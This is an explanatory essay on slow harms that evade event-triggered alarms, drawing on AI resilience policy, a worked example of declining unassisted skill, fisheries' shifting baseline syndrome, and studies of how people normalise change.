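# Shifting baselines and slow harms that never set off an alarm

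## Why an alarm set for sudden harm can miss slow harm

A slow harm is a loss that builds up through many small steps, none of which prompts a response alone. In antibiotic resistance, for example, doctors and patients overuse the drugs, some bacteria survive, and over the years the drugs stop working on them, but no single prescription does damage that a hospital would report. People who study disasters and regulation have long worried about such losses. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has added possible new ones, including the loss of skills that people stop practising once a tool does the work, and the loss of trust in each other and in what they read.

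Most systems for dealing with harm respond to events. A smoke detector goes off when it detects smoke, and an accident inquiry begins after an accident. Such systems work well for shocks, which are sudden jumps in whatever people are monitoring, but badly for drift, a small persistent change in the same quantity, because drift includes no distinct event to trigger a response.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) sorts crises by whether they begin fast or slowly and whether they end fast or slowly. It gives the attacks of September 11, 2001 as the likely modern example of the fast kind, which most crisis research has studied. A creeping crisis begins and ends slowly. It builds over months or years, produces small warning events, and gets only patchy attention from the authorities. Slow harm can also cause sudden harm, as when a gradually warming climate leads to forest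 fires that look like separate shocks. An alarm set for fires will sound, but late, and once crews put a fire out, attention tends to fade while the warming continues.

### What resilience waits for

Resilience is the capacity of a system to limit harm, adapt and recover while keeping its core functions. In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) define it more briefly as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" and compare it with three other ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis means estimating the dangers in advance and trying to reduce them. Precaution means holding the technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. Liability means making whoever caused an injury pay for it. Resilience means letting the technology go ahead and preparing to cope with any harm that follows. Their example is a power company in a storm, whose resilience depends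 on how few households lose electricity and how fast the company restores it to those that do.

Marchant and Stevens write in a footnote that preparation for resilience can start early, but that the costly part, putting the measures into effect, "is not triggered until actual harm occurs". They also think resilience suits complex systems that may produce sudden surprises. Slow harm is occurring all the time, so no single moment clearly triggers the measures. But their toolbox also includes monitoring for early detection and reviews at fixed intervals, neither of which needs a disaster to start it. The weakness is therefore in resilience that relies solely on an event to start it, and a government could easily build that version by accident.

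The definition reached AI policy largely through *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay argues that people should treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. It centres its policy advice on resilience and quotes Marchant and Stevens at length. When it applies resilience to AI, it discusses accidents and attacks involving deployed systems, and shocks such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). But it also lists many large-scale risks that need not arrive as incidents, such as eroding social trust, a polluted information ecosystem and a declining free press. It links these to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, the risk that many smaller harms together weaken society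 until it fails badly, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the result would threaten humanity's existence.

In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that they had presented resilience as a way to handle potentially catastrophic risks, and "should have been clearer" that it also has an important role for "more diffuse risks". That seems right, but the practical problem remains, because a diffuse risk may never produce the incident that would trigger a response.

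Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly arguing against nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls on chips, licences for building or distributing models, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They object that the know-how is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh, and that relying on a few guarded suppliers creates single points of failure. They concede that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation looks appealing and possibly necessary. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) again contrast nonproliferation, which depends on one chokepoint, with resilience, which spreads defences across society. The choice between them only partly addresses slow harm, because a licensed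 model from a well-guarded company can erode its users' skills as much as a leaked one can.

### Indicator, baseline, trigger, responder

A system that responds to harm needs something to measure, a baseline to compare it with, a rule for when to act, and someone to act. Slow harm can make it fail at any of these points.

For many slow harms, nobody has an indicator, a quantity measured repeatedly to stand for something that matters. A firm that gives its staff an AI tool will count the finished work, which may well improve, but has no everyday reason to check how well they do without the tool. Public records can miss slow harms too. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, draws on news stories, so its contents depend on what gets selected as news, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. A one-point decline does not make the news, so it would not enter the database that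 way.

The baseline is the past state against which someone judges the present one. If that past state is always last quarter or last year, it declines along with what it is meant to check, so each comparison is accurate yet reassuring. This can happen without anyone lying or being careless, just because the most recent figure is the easiest to find.

A trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges or permits someone to act. AI laws that attach duties to a defined "incident" have triggers, for example. A trigger is usually a threshold, such as a number of injuries, a sum of money or a drop of so many points. The threshold has to be above the indicator's ordinary ups and downs, or the alarm will go off constantly. Slow drift can stay below that threshold for as long as it continues.

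That leaves the responder, the person or body who has to act. Risk managers and crisis managers both tend to leave creeping threats to someone else. An article in *Risk & Regulation* (2019), a magazine from the London School of Economics, places these threats in a "Twilight Zone" because risk managers cannot define them precisely enough to assess, and crisis managers turn them away for not having reached the threshold of a real crisis. Even a responder who has seen the evidence may not act. Boin and colleagues describe how experts warned for years about organised crime in the Netherlands while politicians gave it no priority, until a gunman killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019. The next day politicians professed shock and called for an integrated approach. They now had an event to respond to, although the information had hardly changed overnight.

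Kapoor and Narayanan add a more mundane and probably more general reason, which is that resilience needs legislators to find money, agencies to work together, and somebody to build early warning systems. The US federal government does all of these poorly, whereas restricting a few companies needs only the executive branch. They are writing about the misuse of AI, where an attack might draw attention to the problem. Efforts to address a gradual decline in skill have to compete for the same scarce coordination without such an event.

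### Ten points in ten years

Suppose an organisation's staff use an AI tool every day, and each quarter the organisation tests them without it. The results form an index of unassisted skill that starts at 100. True skill falls by one point a year, or a quarter of a point each quarter. The index also varies for reasons unrelated to skill, such as an easier set of questions or a bad week. This random noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two readings in three are within 2 points of the true level. The alarm sounds if the index drops 8 points or more from one quarter to the next.

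The alarm compares two readings, and both are noisy. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from quarter to quarter, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 points. If skill were perfectly steady, noise would have to account for the whole of an 8-point drop. That is 8 ÷ 2.83 = 2.83 standard deviations below the average (the matching numbers are a coincidence), which has a chance of about 0.23% per comparison. When skill is falling, the drift accounts for a quarter of a point, so noise has to account for only 7.75 points. That is 2.74 standard deviations, and the chance rises to about 0.31%.

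Ten years contain forty such comparisons. The chance of at least one alarm is one minus the chance of forty silences:

- with the decline, 1 − (1 − 0.0031)⁴⁰ ≈ 12%
- with nothing wrong, 1 − (1 − 0.0023)⁴⁰ ≈ 9%

Neighbouring comparisons share a reading, so they are not quite independent, but correcting for this changes either answer by less than 0.1 percentage points. The same rule is far more likely to detect the loss if it happens all at once.

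| True skill over ten years | Chance of an alarm in one comparison | Chance the alarm ever sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.23% | 9% |
| Falls 1 point a year | 0.31% | 12% |
| Falls 10 points in a single quarter, otherwise steady | 76% in that quarter | 78% |

By the end of the gradual decline, the staff have lost 10 points of skill, and there is an 88% chance that the alarm has never gone off. With nothing wrong, that chance would be 91%, so the alarm's silence is almost useless as evidence. If the alarm did go off, that would not be much better evidence, because most of the 12% chance of an alarm during the decline comes from noise that would have set it off anyway. A manager who heard it and then found no cause in that quarter's results could reasonably dismiss it.

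Lowering the trigger from 8 points to 4 would make the alarm sound over ten years with a probability above 95%, whether or not skill is falling, so the staff would learn to ignore it. Comparing the last quarter with the very first one works much better. If skill is falling, the expected gap between those quarters is 10 points against the same 2.83 points of noise, so this one comparison meets the original 8-point rule about 76% of the time, compared with only 0.23% if skill has held steady. The organisation only needs to have kept the first reading and to have a reason to look at it. Statistical charts for detecting drift go further by adding up small departures as they come.

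The story usually used to illustrate this failure, in which a frog jumps out of hot water but sits in a slowly heating pot until it boils, is false as biology. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, warmed bullfrogs by about 0.3 °C a minute in a dry metal container with a half-open lid and recorded each frog's body temperature as it left. Only some of the severely dehydrated frogs failed to leave. Carilo Filho, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Natural history predicts patterns of thermal vulnerability in amphibians*, warmed amphibians in shallow water by 0.25 °C a minute and had to put a net over the chamber to stop them escaping. The story did have some early support, since in 1875 the German experimenter Carl Fratscher reported that frogs stayed put and died in water he heated more slowly still.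 But a healthy frog seems to leave when its body reaches a certain temperature, however fast it warmed. That is a better rule than the 8-point alarm, which ignores the level.

### Late answers and harmless changes

Some harms that people notice late are sudden. Marchant and Stevens list the slow response to the contamination of drinking water in Flint, Michigan, which began in 2014. Lead had gradually built up on the inner coating of the city's iron pipes, and it came loose when the city sent river water through them without corrosion inhibitors. The release therefore had a definite start, and regular tests of the right taps might have shown a jump. A trigger set for shocks could have worked if it had those readings and someone was willing to act on them. Faster measurement and a more alert responder would help in a case like that, but not with the skill index, where the organisation already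 has every reading on time.

For the design of alarms, COVID-19 probably belongs with Flint, because infections multiplied within weeks and almost any count of cases would have shown the rise. A government that ignored it failed to respond to a signal it could already see. Boin and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a creeping crisis because it arrived in full view while governments carried on as normal, which is a fair description of the attention it received.

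Some slow change harms nobody. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and it is hard to say what they have lost. Resilience in Marchant and Stevens's sense allows for change as long as the system's core values and functions survive. The ten-point drop in the skill index, to 90, does not show whether the organisation has been harmed, because that depends on what it needs the skill for. If a reliable backup is available whenever the tool fails, and nobody relies on the staff to check the tool's output, the decline may be worth accepting in return for better work. If the staff are there to catch the tool's mistakes, the organisation is losing a safeguard it thinks it has.

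## Shifting baseline syndrome in fisheries and the proposed remedies

The organisation with the skill index could find its ten-point loss by comparing the latest reading with the first. Fisheries scientists often cannot do this, because nobody took a first reading or because it survives only in forms they do not count as data. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, about the baselines his colleagues were using instead. The essay became influential in ecology, and *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) counted 1,560 citations of it.

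### Pauly's argument

Shifting baseline syndrome is the tendency of each generation to take the conditions it first knew as normal. Pauly described it among fisheries scientists. A researcher starting a career learns which species live in a region and how large the stocks are (a stock is a population of fish managed as one unit), and takes those first figures as the baseline. Over the next few decades fishing reduces the stocks, and the researcher may measure that decline quite accurately. But the researcher's successor takes the smaller stocks as the baseline, so the earlier losses are no longer counted. After several generations, scientists are judging the sea and setting recovery targets against a state that their predecessors would have called depleted.

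The same thing can happen to the skill index if its managers change. Suppose one manager runs the tests for the first five years and another for the next five, and each compares the latest reading with the first of their own tenure. Each should expect a gap of about 5 points, instead of 10 over the whole decade. With the same noise as before, the measured gap would meet the 8-point rule only about 14% of the time, compared with 76% for the full decade. The early readings are still on file, but the second manager has no particular reason to look at them.

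Others had seen the pattern before Pauly named it. Alleway and colleagues found a 1903 report by H. C. Dannevig, the Australian Superintendent of Fisheries Investigations, on whether fishers thought the supply of Murray cod was steady or declining. The fishers' opinions varied steadily with their age. Dannevig used this as evidence about the cod supply, which is reasonable if the older men remembered correctly.

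### Two ways of forgetting

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Papworth and colleagues distinguished generational amnesia from personal amnesia. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget it and come to believe that things were always as they are now. A young fisher who has never heard of large groupers and an old one who has forgotten them might give a surveyor the same answer.

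To show generational or personal amnesia, a researcher needs biological data confirming that the environment changed, and people's perceptions must be checkable against those data. For generational amnesia, knowledge of the past must also differ by age or experience, with younger people knowing less. For personal amnesia, people who were there at the time must describe the past as being like the present. A survey that finds only that old and young people disagree is not enough, since the old may be exaggerating how good things used to be. Papworth and colleagues tested the idea on common birds in a Yorkshire village. Soga and Gaston (2018) report in *Shifting baseline syndrome* that younger residents in that study were less aware than older ones of how bird numbers had changed over the previous 20 years.

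The best-known test of shifting baseline syndrome in a fishery is a 2005 survey by Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers listed five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many fishing sites that were no longer productive. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs.

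Some of that gap reflects experience rather than beliefs, because a man who has fished for fifty years has seen more places fail and had more chances at a record day than a beginner. The more telling result is that few of the young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, or that sites close to shore had ever been productive, although people who had caught those fish were still alive. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes something similar in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, where 73% of the older fishers who used beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore) recognised one species of shark as overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Those two beliefs lead to different policies, because people who think a population was always small have no reason to try to rebuild it.

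The pattern is common, though not universal. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 case studies and found that younger people tend to hold lower baselines for climate, pollution and natural resources as well as wildlife. For *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones and colleagues (2020) asked 330 people about ten British bird species and compared the answers with long-term counts. Older people's answers about the past matched the counts better, and older people were also more likely to see a need to conserve three declining species.

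But a year later Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor or manage birds in England. Their experience had no significant effect on what they thought the current, maximum or target numbers of six species were. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect, but its power analysis (a calculation of what a larger sample could detect) suggested that any effect would be too small to matter in practice. One likely explanation is that people who work with bird counts can look up past numbers, so their views depend less on when they were born. If so, missing records cause the syndrome at least as much as human psychology does, which is encouraging because records are easier to fix.

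### Fish on a board in Key West

Surveys like these measure what people believe but cannot show how customers behave while a product slowly gets worse. Old holiday photographs from Key West, Florida, offer a clue. Fishing boats there hung the day's largest catches on a board at the dock, so that passengers could pose with them and captains could advertise. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured the fish in photographs from 1956 to 1985 against the height of the board, and took similar photographs in 2007. Across 1,275 fish, the mean weight fell 88%, from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg.

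Small species had replaced big ones, but the fish within each group had mostly not shrunk. Sharks were an exception, as their average length fell by more than half. In the late 1950s, large groupers made up a quarter of the fish on the boards and two-thirds of their weight. By 2007, snappers, averaging about 34 cm, made up 72% of the fish. Bans on catching goliath grouper from 1990 and Nassau grouper from 1997 caused part of the change, but the decline remained significant even when McClenachan excluded every species that fishers may no longer keep.

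Average length would have been a poor early warning of a major change in the reef. Groupers fell from 25% of the fish in the late 1950s to 12% in the photographs from 1965 to 1979. Mean length fell only from 91.7 cm to 90.0 cm, partly because other fairly large fish, such as permits and jacks, had replaced the groupers.

Customers do not seem to have reacted to the smaller fish. In 2007 dollars, a day's trip cost between $40 and $48 per person throughout the half-century. From 1982 to 2006, neither the number of trips nor the average number of passengers changed significantly. McClenachan attributes this to a shifted baseline among recreational fishers. That is plausible, but she did not interview them, and tourists may be paying mainly for a day at sea, in which case they would accept small fish whatever they believed about the past. Either way, officials who relied on falling demand to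 detect damage to the reef would have missed it.

### Treating anecdotes as data

Pauly wanted fisheries scientists to learn from astronomers and oceanographers, who use very old observations. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he complains that many fisheries scientists still dismiss even sound knowledge of the past as anecdotal. Others have embraced the idea, and Alleway and colleagues list logbooks, artwork and even cookbooks among the sources that ecologists now search.

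Historical research can change official practice. In eastern Australia, researchers found that people had persistently fished snapper before the start date of the stock assessments. Scientists then reconstructed catches for up to 60 earlier years and moved the start of the assessment model back. Longer records also tend to reveal larger losses. McClenachan cites an estimate that cod on Canada's Scotian Shelf are at 4% of their 1850s biomass (the total weight of living fish). She also notes that every green turtle nesting population with at least 40 years of observations was below 40% of its historical abundance, while populations with shorter records varied greatly.

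Old sources are selective, though. The Key West boards held only the biggest fish of the day, so they are poor evidence of the average size of fish in the sea. McClenachan could compare them across decades because the same photographer worked for the same purpose until 1985 and the boats still operated in much the same way. Few archives are so easy to compare over time, and Alleway and colleagues point out that archives also tend to preserve some people's accounts and leave out others'.

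Many places have few historical records to recover. Most European biodiversity monitoring schemes started late in the 20th century, when human pressures had already passed half their current level, according to a study that Soga and Gaston cite. They add that even very good evidence does not always persuade people, so a recovered record may still go unused.

### Estimating a stock that nobody has fished

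Fisheries managers also use a baseline that does not depend on anyone's memory, called unfished biomass, which is the weight a stock would reach if nobody fished it. Scientists estimate it with a model of how the fish grow, reproduce and die, which they fit to past catches and surveys. Managers then express the present stock as a fraction of that estimate, and might restrict fishing when it falls below, say, 40%. The geochemist Clair Patterson drew a related distinction between the lead levels typical of modern people and natural lead levels.

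Unlike last year's stock, this reference point does not automatically fall as the fish decline, but it can be wrong from the start. Suppose a stock weighed 100,000 tonnes before fishing began, had dropped to 60,000 by the time anyone kept records, and weighs 30,000 now. If the modeller assumes that the first recorded stock was unfished, the present stock comes out at 50% of the unfished level, above the 40% limit, when it is really at 30%. This is the problem Pauly described, but it now comes from an assumption in the model rather than a scientist's memory, and it may be harder to spot there.

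Researchers reduced this problem for Baltic Sea cod by reconstructing the stock's size before the Second World War. They concluded that this larger stock could serve as a reference for biomass under light fishing, and managers included the new baselines in their reference points. Alleway and colleagues note that the work also led researchers to examine climate, marine mammals that eat cod, and eutrophication (an excess of nutrients in the water). These factors matter because they can reduce the number of fish a sea can support. A manager who kept using the old estimate would then blame fishing for all of the loss, and might set a target that the stock could not reach even without fishing.

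### Protected areas as living comparisons

Researchers can compare fished areas with unfished ones today, without reconstructing past conditions. McClenachan cites research that found more than 60 times as much top-predator biomass per unit area of reef in the remote northwestern Hawaiian Islands as in the heavily fished main islands. In the Line Islands, further south, top predators made up 85% of the fish biomass on remote, well-protected reefs and 19% on more heavily fished ones.

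Some of the gap between remote and populated islands may have causes other than fishing, such as pollution. Comparing a fished area with a nearby reserve is fairer, because warming or dirty water is likely to affect both. The Encyclopedia of Puget Sound's *Baseline reference levels* describes such comparisons near Edmonds, Hood Canal and the San Juan Islands in Washington State, where the differences between reserves and their surroundings suggest that fishing has harmed rockfish and lingcod. A similar comparison for the skill index would need a group of staff who keep working without the AI tool. If their scores fell too, the tool would probably not be the main cause.

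A nearby reserve is also an imperfect baseline, because people usually fished there before it was closed. Large fish recover slowly, so a young reserve is only partly recovered and may greatly understate what the place could hold. Wide-ranging species also swim out of the reserve and get caught. McCay and Jones (2011) write that human activity has long been part of the ecosystem in many seas, which limits where governments can create no-fishing areas.

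Protecting an area does not cure the syndrome by itself either. The Dogger Bank, a large sandbank in the North Sea, is a candidate for protection under European law. People have affected it since before the 16th century, but Soga and Gaston report that its conservation targets came only from present-day data. Managers who meet those targets will protect the bank in its depleted state.

### Asking older people

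Talking to older people costs less than the other remedies. Soga and Gaston recommend education that passes environmental knowledge from older generations to younger ones, along with restoring nature, collecting more data and getting people outdoors. The 2020 survey about British birds supports learning from older people, since the older participants knew more about the past.

It is less clear how much such contact can help. Old people can suffer from personal amnesia, and research on recall gives no reason to assume that memory is equally reliable across individuals and cultures. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, a press release about the Yorkshire research, warns that time can warp both individual and collective memories, and concludes that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring. Even the oldest living fisher started with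 a baseline that earlier fishing had lowered. Contact also helps only if the young believe what they hear, and they may dismiss stories about giant fish as exaggeration.

Older people's memories are most valuable where there are no records to check them against. The best use of these memories may therefore be to write them down while the people are alive, with dates and places, so that researchers can compare the accounts with each other and with any physical evidence they find.

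It is also uncertain to what extent a better memory of past conditions would change decisions. In 2018 Soga and Gaston described several feedback loops in which people who accept a degraded environment do less to protect it, so the next generation grows up with something worse. Each loop is plausible, but Soga and Gaston knew of no quantitative analysis of how the syndrome affects conservation policy, and said very little was known about how strong the loops are.

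### Which past to choose

Every remedy so far assumes that someone has decided which past matters. In *Beyond Baselines*, Campbell, Gray and colleagues (2009) agree that Pauly's logic is compelling, but question how people use it. Deciding what past ecosystems looked like, and whether and how to reconstruct them, involves value judgements. Campbell and colleagues want those judgements made openly, with social scientists and the people who use the resource taking part.

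The measured decline depends on the starting date. From the late 1950s to 2007, the mean length of a Key West trophy fish fell by 54%. From the early 1980s, close to when conventional fisheries data begin, it fell by 29%, though the photographs from the early 1980s contain only 41 fish. An earlier starting date would probably show a greater loss, because commercial fishers had been catching large groupers since at least the 1880s and had reduced the number of reef sharks in the 1930s and 1940s.

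The choice of baseline can also do political damage. Alleway and colleagues argue that colonisers used the image of a past untouched by people to justify taking land from Indigenous communities who had looked after it for thousands of years. A conservation programme that treats "before humans" as the natural state can repeat that mistake by excluding people whose practices helped to produce the landscape it aims to restore.

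Some past states cannot be restored. Protecting habitat, for example, cannot bring back an extinct species. *Anthropocene Baselines* argues that many ecosystems cannot or will not return to their historical range, and that managers of places dominated by people should look for new reference points based on what is socially and ecologically sustainable. Where a return is possible, people may not want it. Goliath grouper have been increasing in Florida, and *Should the critically endangered goliath grouper Epinephelus itajara be culled in Florida* describes anglers and spear-fishers who want a cull because they blame the species for declines in lobster and snapper. In a survey of 167 dive and fishing charters, 45% thought the growing population was harming the habitats where they worked. The paper attributes such views to shifted baselines. Some of these people may be wrong about what is normal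 for the reef, but others may know that the groupers were once common and still prefer a reef with more snapper.

Soga and Gaston concede that no single baseline is correct or desirable. Pauly's argument can still hold, because a baseline can measure how much has changed as well as serve as a goal, and the objections about values and irreversibility mostly concern its use as a goal. A manager can report that a fish stock is at 4% of its 1850s level without promising to restore it, and people can then discuss how much recovery they want and who should pay for it.

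Refusing to pick a date still involves a value judgement. Using present-day data for the Dogger Bank amounted to choosing the present as the baseline without arguing for it. When a date is stated with reasons, a fisher or a neighbouring community can object that it is too early, too late or unfair to them. This will not help people who have no say in the decision, so it only partly answers Alleway and colleagues, but it is better than a baseline that nobody remembers choosing. The new reference points in *Anthropocene Baselines* carry a similar risk, because a standard based on what seems achievable today could slip again in twenty years. Managers could guard against that by publishing the historical figure beside the new one.

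The skill index also has an arbitrary baseline. It is set to 100 at the organisation's first test, and staff may already have lost some skills to older software by then. Even so, a manager can compare later scores with the first one, say that staff have lost 10 points since then, and ask whether anyone needs the lost skills back.

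## How individuals come to see change as normal

People can forget a change they lived through, and they seem to forget changes in the weather within a few years. But people also report declines that are hard to find in repeated surveys, so their impressions can understate or overstate change.

### How soon people stop remarking on unusual weather

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated how quickly this forgetting happens from how often people mention the weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets from 12.8 million people in the mainland United States, posted between March 2014 and November 2016, and selected those containing weather words. For each county and each week of the year, they compared the temperature with the local average for 1981–1990. Because some counties had warmed since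 then and others had cooled, by amounts that varied with the season, the researchers could test whether people commented less on the same unusual temperature in places that had already had it for years.

In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C below the 1980s average prompted extra tweets about the weather at first, but after more than five years of such weeks the effect had disappeared. The response to unusually hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues inferred that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, and that experience from two to four years earlier counts most.

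If a baseline like this is a plain average of the period from two to eight years ago, its centre is five years back. When change is steady, the gap a person notices is therefore five years' worth of change, however long the change has been going on. If a manager remembered the skill index in this way, then after ten years the true loss would be 10 points and the manager would sense a shortfall of 5. After another ten years of the same decline, the true loss would be 20 points, but the manager would still sense a shortfall of 5, so the staff would always seem a little below par without seeming to get worse.

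Moore and colleagues applied their estimated moving baseline to 40 runs of a climate model with high emissions. The United States becomes much hotter over this century relative to a fixed baseline, but its temperature stays only slightly above normal relative to the moving one, and on average 26% of years seem cooler than normal.

People may stop mentioning strange weather without having adapted to it emotionally. When the researchers scored the mood of tweets that contained no weather words, extreme temperatures still went with more negative tweets after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them. *Variable and dynamic associations between hot weather, thermal comfort* describes a similar pattern over a single summer. By the end of the summer, participants found the same heat cooler and more comfortable, but the researchers detected no change in its link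 to their emotional state.

The two-to-eight-year figure is only a rough guide. The communication researcher Yotam Ophir told Gizmodo that Twitter users tend to be young, highly educated and urban. A 22-year-old has few years of weather to remember, which could by itself shorten the estimated baseline. People may also stop tweeting about the heat even though they know summers used to be cooler. Moore and colleagues did find that a county's belief in climate change was related to temperature measured against the moving baseline, even after accounting for longer-term warming, but they call this an initial result.

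They also studied only average temperatures, and more dramatic events may be harder to get used to. In *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, a survey of 1,605 people linked record-breaking days to a stronger impression that daytime heat had been worse in 2022 than in earlier years. Weather services identify records by comparing a day with all earlier measurements, so a record does not depend on anyone's memory. However, the record days had no significant effect on belief in climate change.

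### Showing a slow trend as yes or no

One possible remedy is to present the data differently. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some saw a chart of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a chart of whether the lake had frozen each winter. *Informing the Boiling Frog* explains that the researchers generated both data sets with matching correlations, so neither group saw a stronger trend.

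People who saw the lake chart rated climate change's effect on the town higher than people who saw the temperature chart, averaging 7.5 against 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With real data from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across the main experiments, which had 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If ratings are roughly normal, a randomly chosen viewer of the lake chart would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the temperature chart about 61% of the time. Changing the chart is therefore useful, but it does not come close to solving the problem. Grist reports that the effect held even when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures.

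A follow-up with 398 people suggested why. When the researchers asked whether the pattern had clearly shifted at some point, 73% of those who saw yes-or-no data said it had, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The change was gradual in both charts. The yes-or-no chart seems to work partly by making a gradual change look sudden, and people notice sudden changes.

The organisation with the skill index could try this by setting a pass mark of 95 and charting only whether each quarter's reading reaches it. At the start, when true skill is 100, a reading has about a 0.6% chance of falling below 95. That chance rises to 50% after five years and 99.4% after ten. The chart would show a long run of passes, a few mixed years and then a run of failures. The pass mark, like the freezing point of water, would stay the same whatever the managers had come to regard as normal.

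A pass-or-fail chart can mislead a manager, who may see a sudden collapse around year five and waste time looking for whatever went wrong that year. The choice of pass mark also matters a great deal, because with a mark of 85 the chart would show almost all passes for the whole decade. Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, told Grist that yes-or-no charts tend to lose some of the data's complexity. An organisation could keep the original scores beside the simpler chart, so that anyone alarmed by the chart can check how fast the decline was.

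Liu and colleagues measured how serious people thought the change was, but not whether anyone then did more about it. Their method also requires a series of measurements to plot, so it cannot help where nobody has kept one.

### When a problem becomes rarer or more common

People may also change what they count as a problem. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. The researchers then cut that share in stages to 6% for some students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed the same barely changed their answers.

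The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was abrupt. It also appeared when they asked students to judge each dot the same way throughout, and even when they offered $10 to the five most consistent students. In the statistical model, the shift was about 30% smaller with the offer of payment than with no instruction, but it was larger when students were asked to be consistent and offered no money.

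The same thing happened with less trivial judgements. In a study of 48 students, those shown fewer and fewer threatening faces began to see milder faces as threats. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments. For some of them, clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, and these students came to reject more of the ambiguous ones, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. An ethics board that had made research in its field more ethical could therefore keep finding about as much to object to and conclude that nothing had improved.

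A less famous experiment in the same paper is more relevant to slow harm. Levari and colleagues recruited 22 students and reversed the procedure for some of them, so that blue dots rose from 6% of the total to 50%. The students who saw this rise became less likely to call the in-between dots blue. If the same applies to mistakes at work, a supervisor who sees more and more of them will gradually stop counting the borderline ones, and the number of recorded mistakes will rise more slowly than the real number. Whether it does apply is very uncertain, because Levari and colleagues did not run the reversed version with faces or ethics proposals.

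Rarity can also make people overlook things. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. Searchers become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas Levari's students became more willing. One possible reason for the difference is that a hidden target is either there or not, while purple and blue have no exact boundary. Because rarity can have either effect, an organisation cannot assume it knows which way its inspectors will err.

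### Believing that people are getting worse

Asking people directly about the past introduces a different error. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) compiled 177 survey questions about whether morality had changed, which pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said morality had declined, and the share saying so did not change significantly over the 70 years. The pattern was similar in 59 other countries.

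Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at 107 questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. The surveys covered about 4.5 million Americans in all. Many of the questions were about specific behaviour, such as whether the person had let a stranger go ahead in a queue during the past year. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. Mastroianni told Nautilus that every year about 90% of people say others treated them with respect the day before.

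One proposed explanation for the belief that people are becoming less moral is that people encounter a lot of bad news about strangers in the present, while bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. This predicts that people should see little or no decline in times they cannot remember. In one study, 387 people rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were in various years, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.27 for 2021, 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20, 5.13 for the year of their birth and 5.14 for 20 years before their birth, so the decline seemed to begin around when they were born. Handley-Miner and Travis M. (2024) repeated the study with 533 people in *Are people less moral than they used to be?* and found the same pattern, but they did not test whether the decline was real.

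Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* questions whether the surveys show that moral decline is an illusion. Most of the repeated questions cover only about 2000 to 2015, and the post argues that "percent of variance explained" can make a large change sound tiny. For example, on one question about trusting other people, trust fell by about 15 points over some 50 years, but the year explained only 0.8% of the variation.

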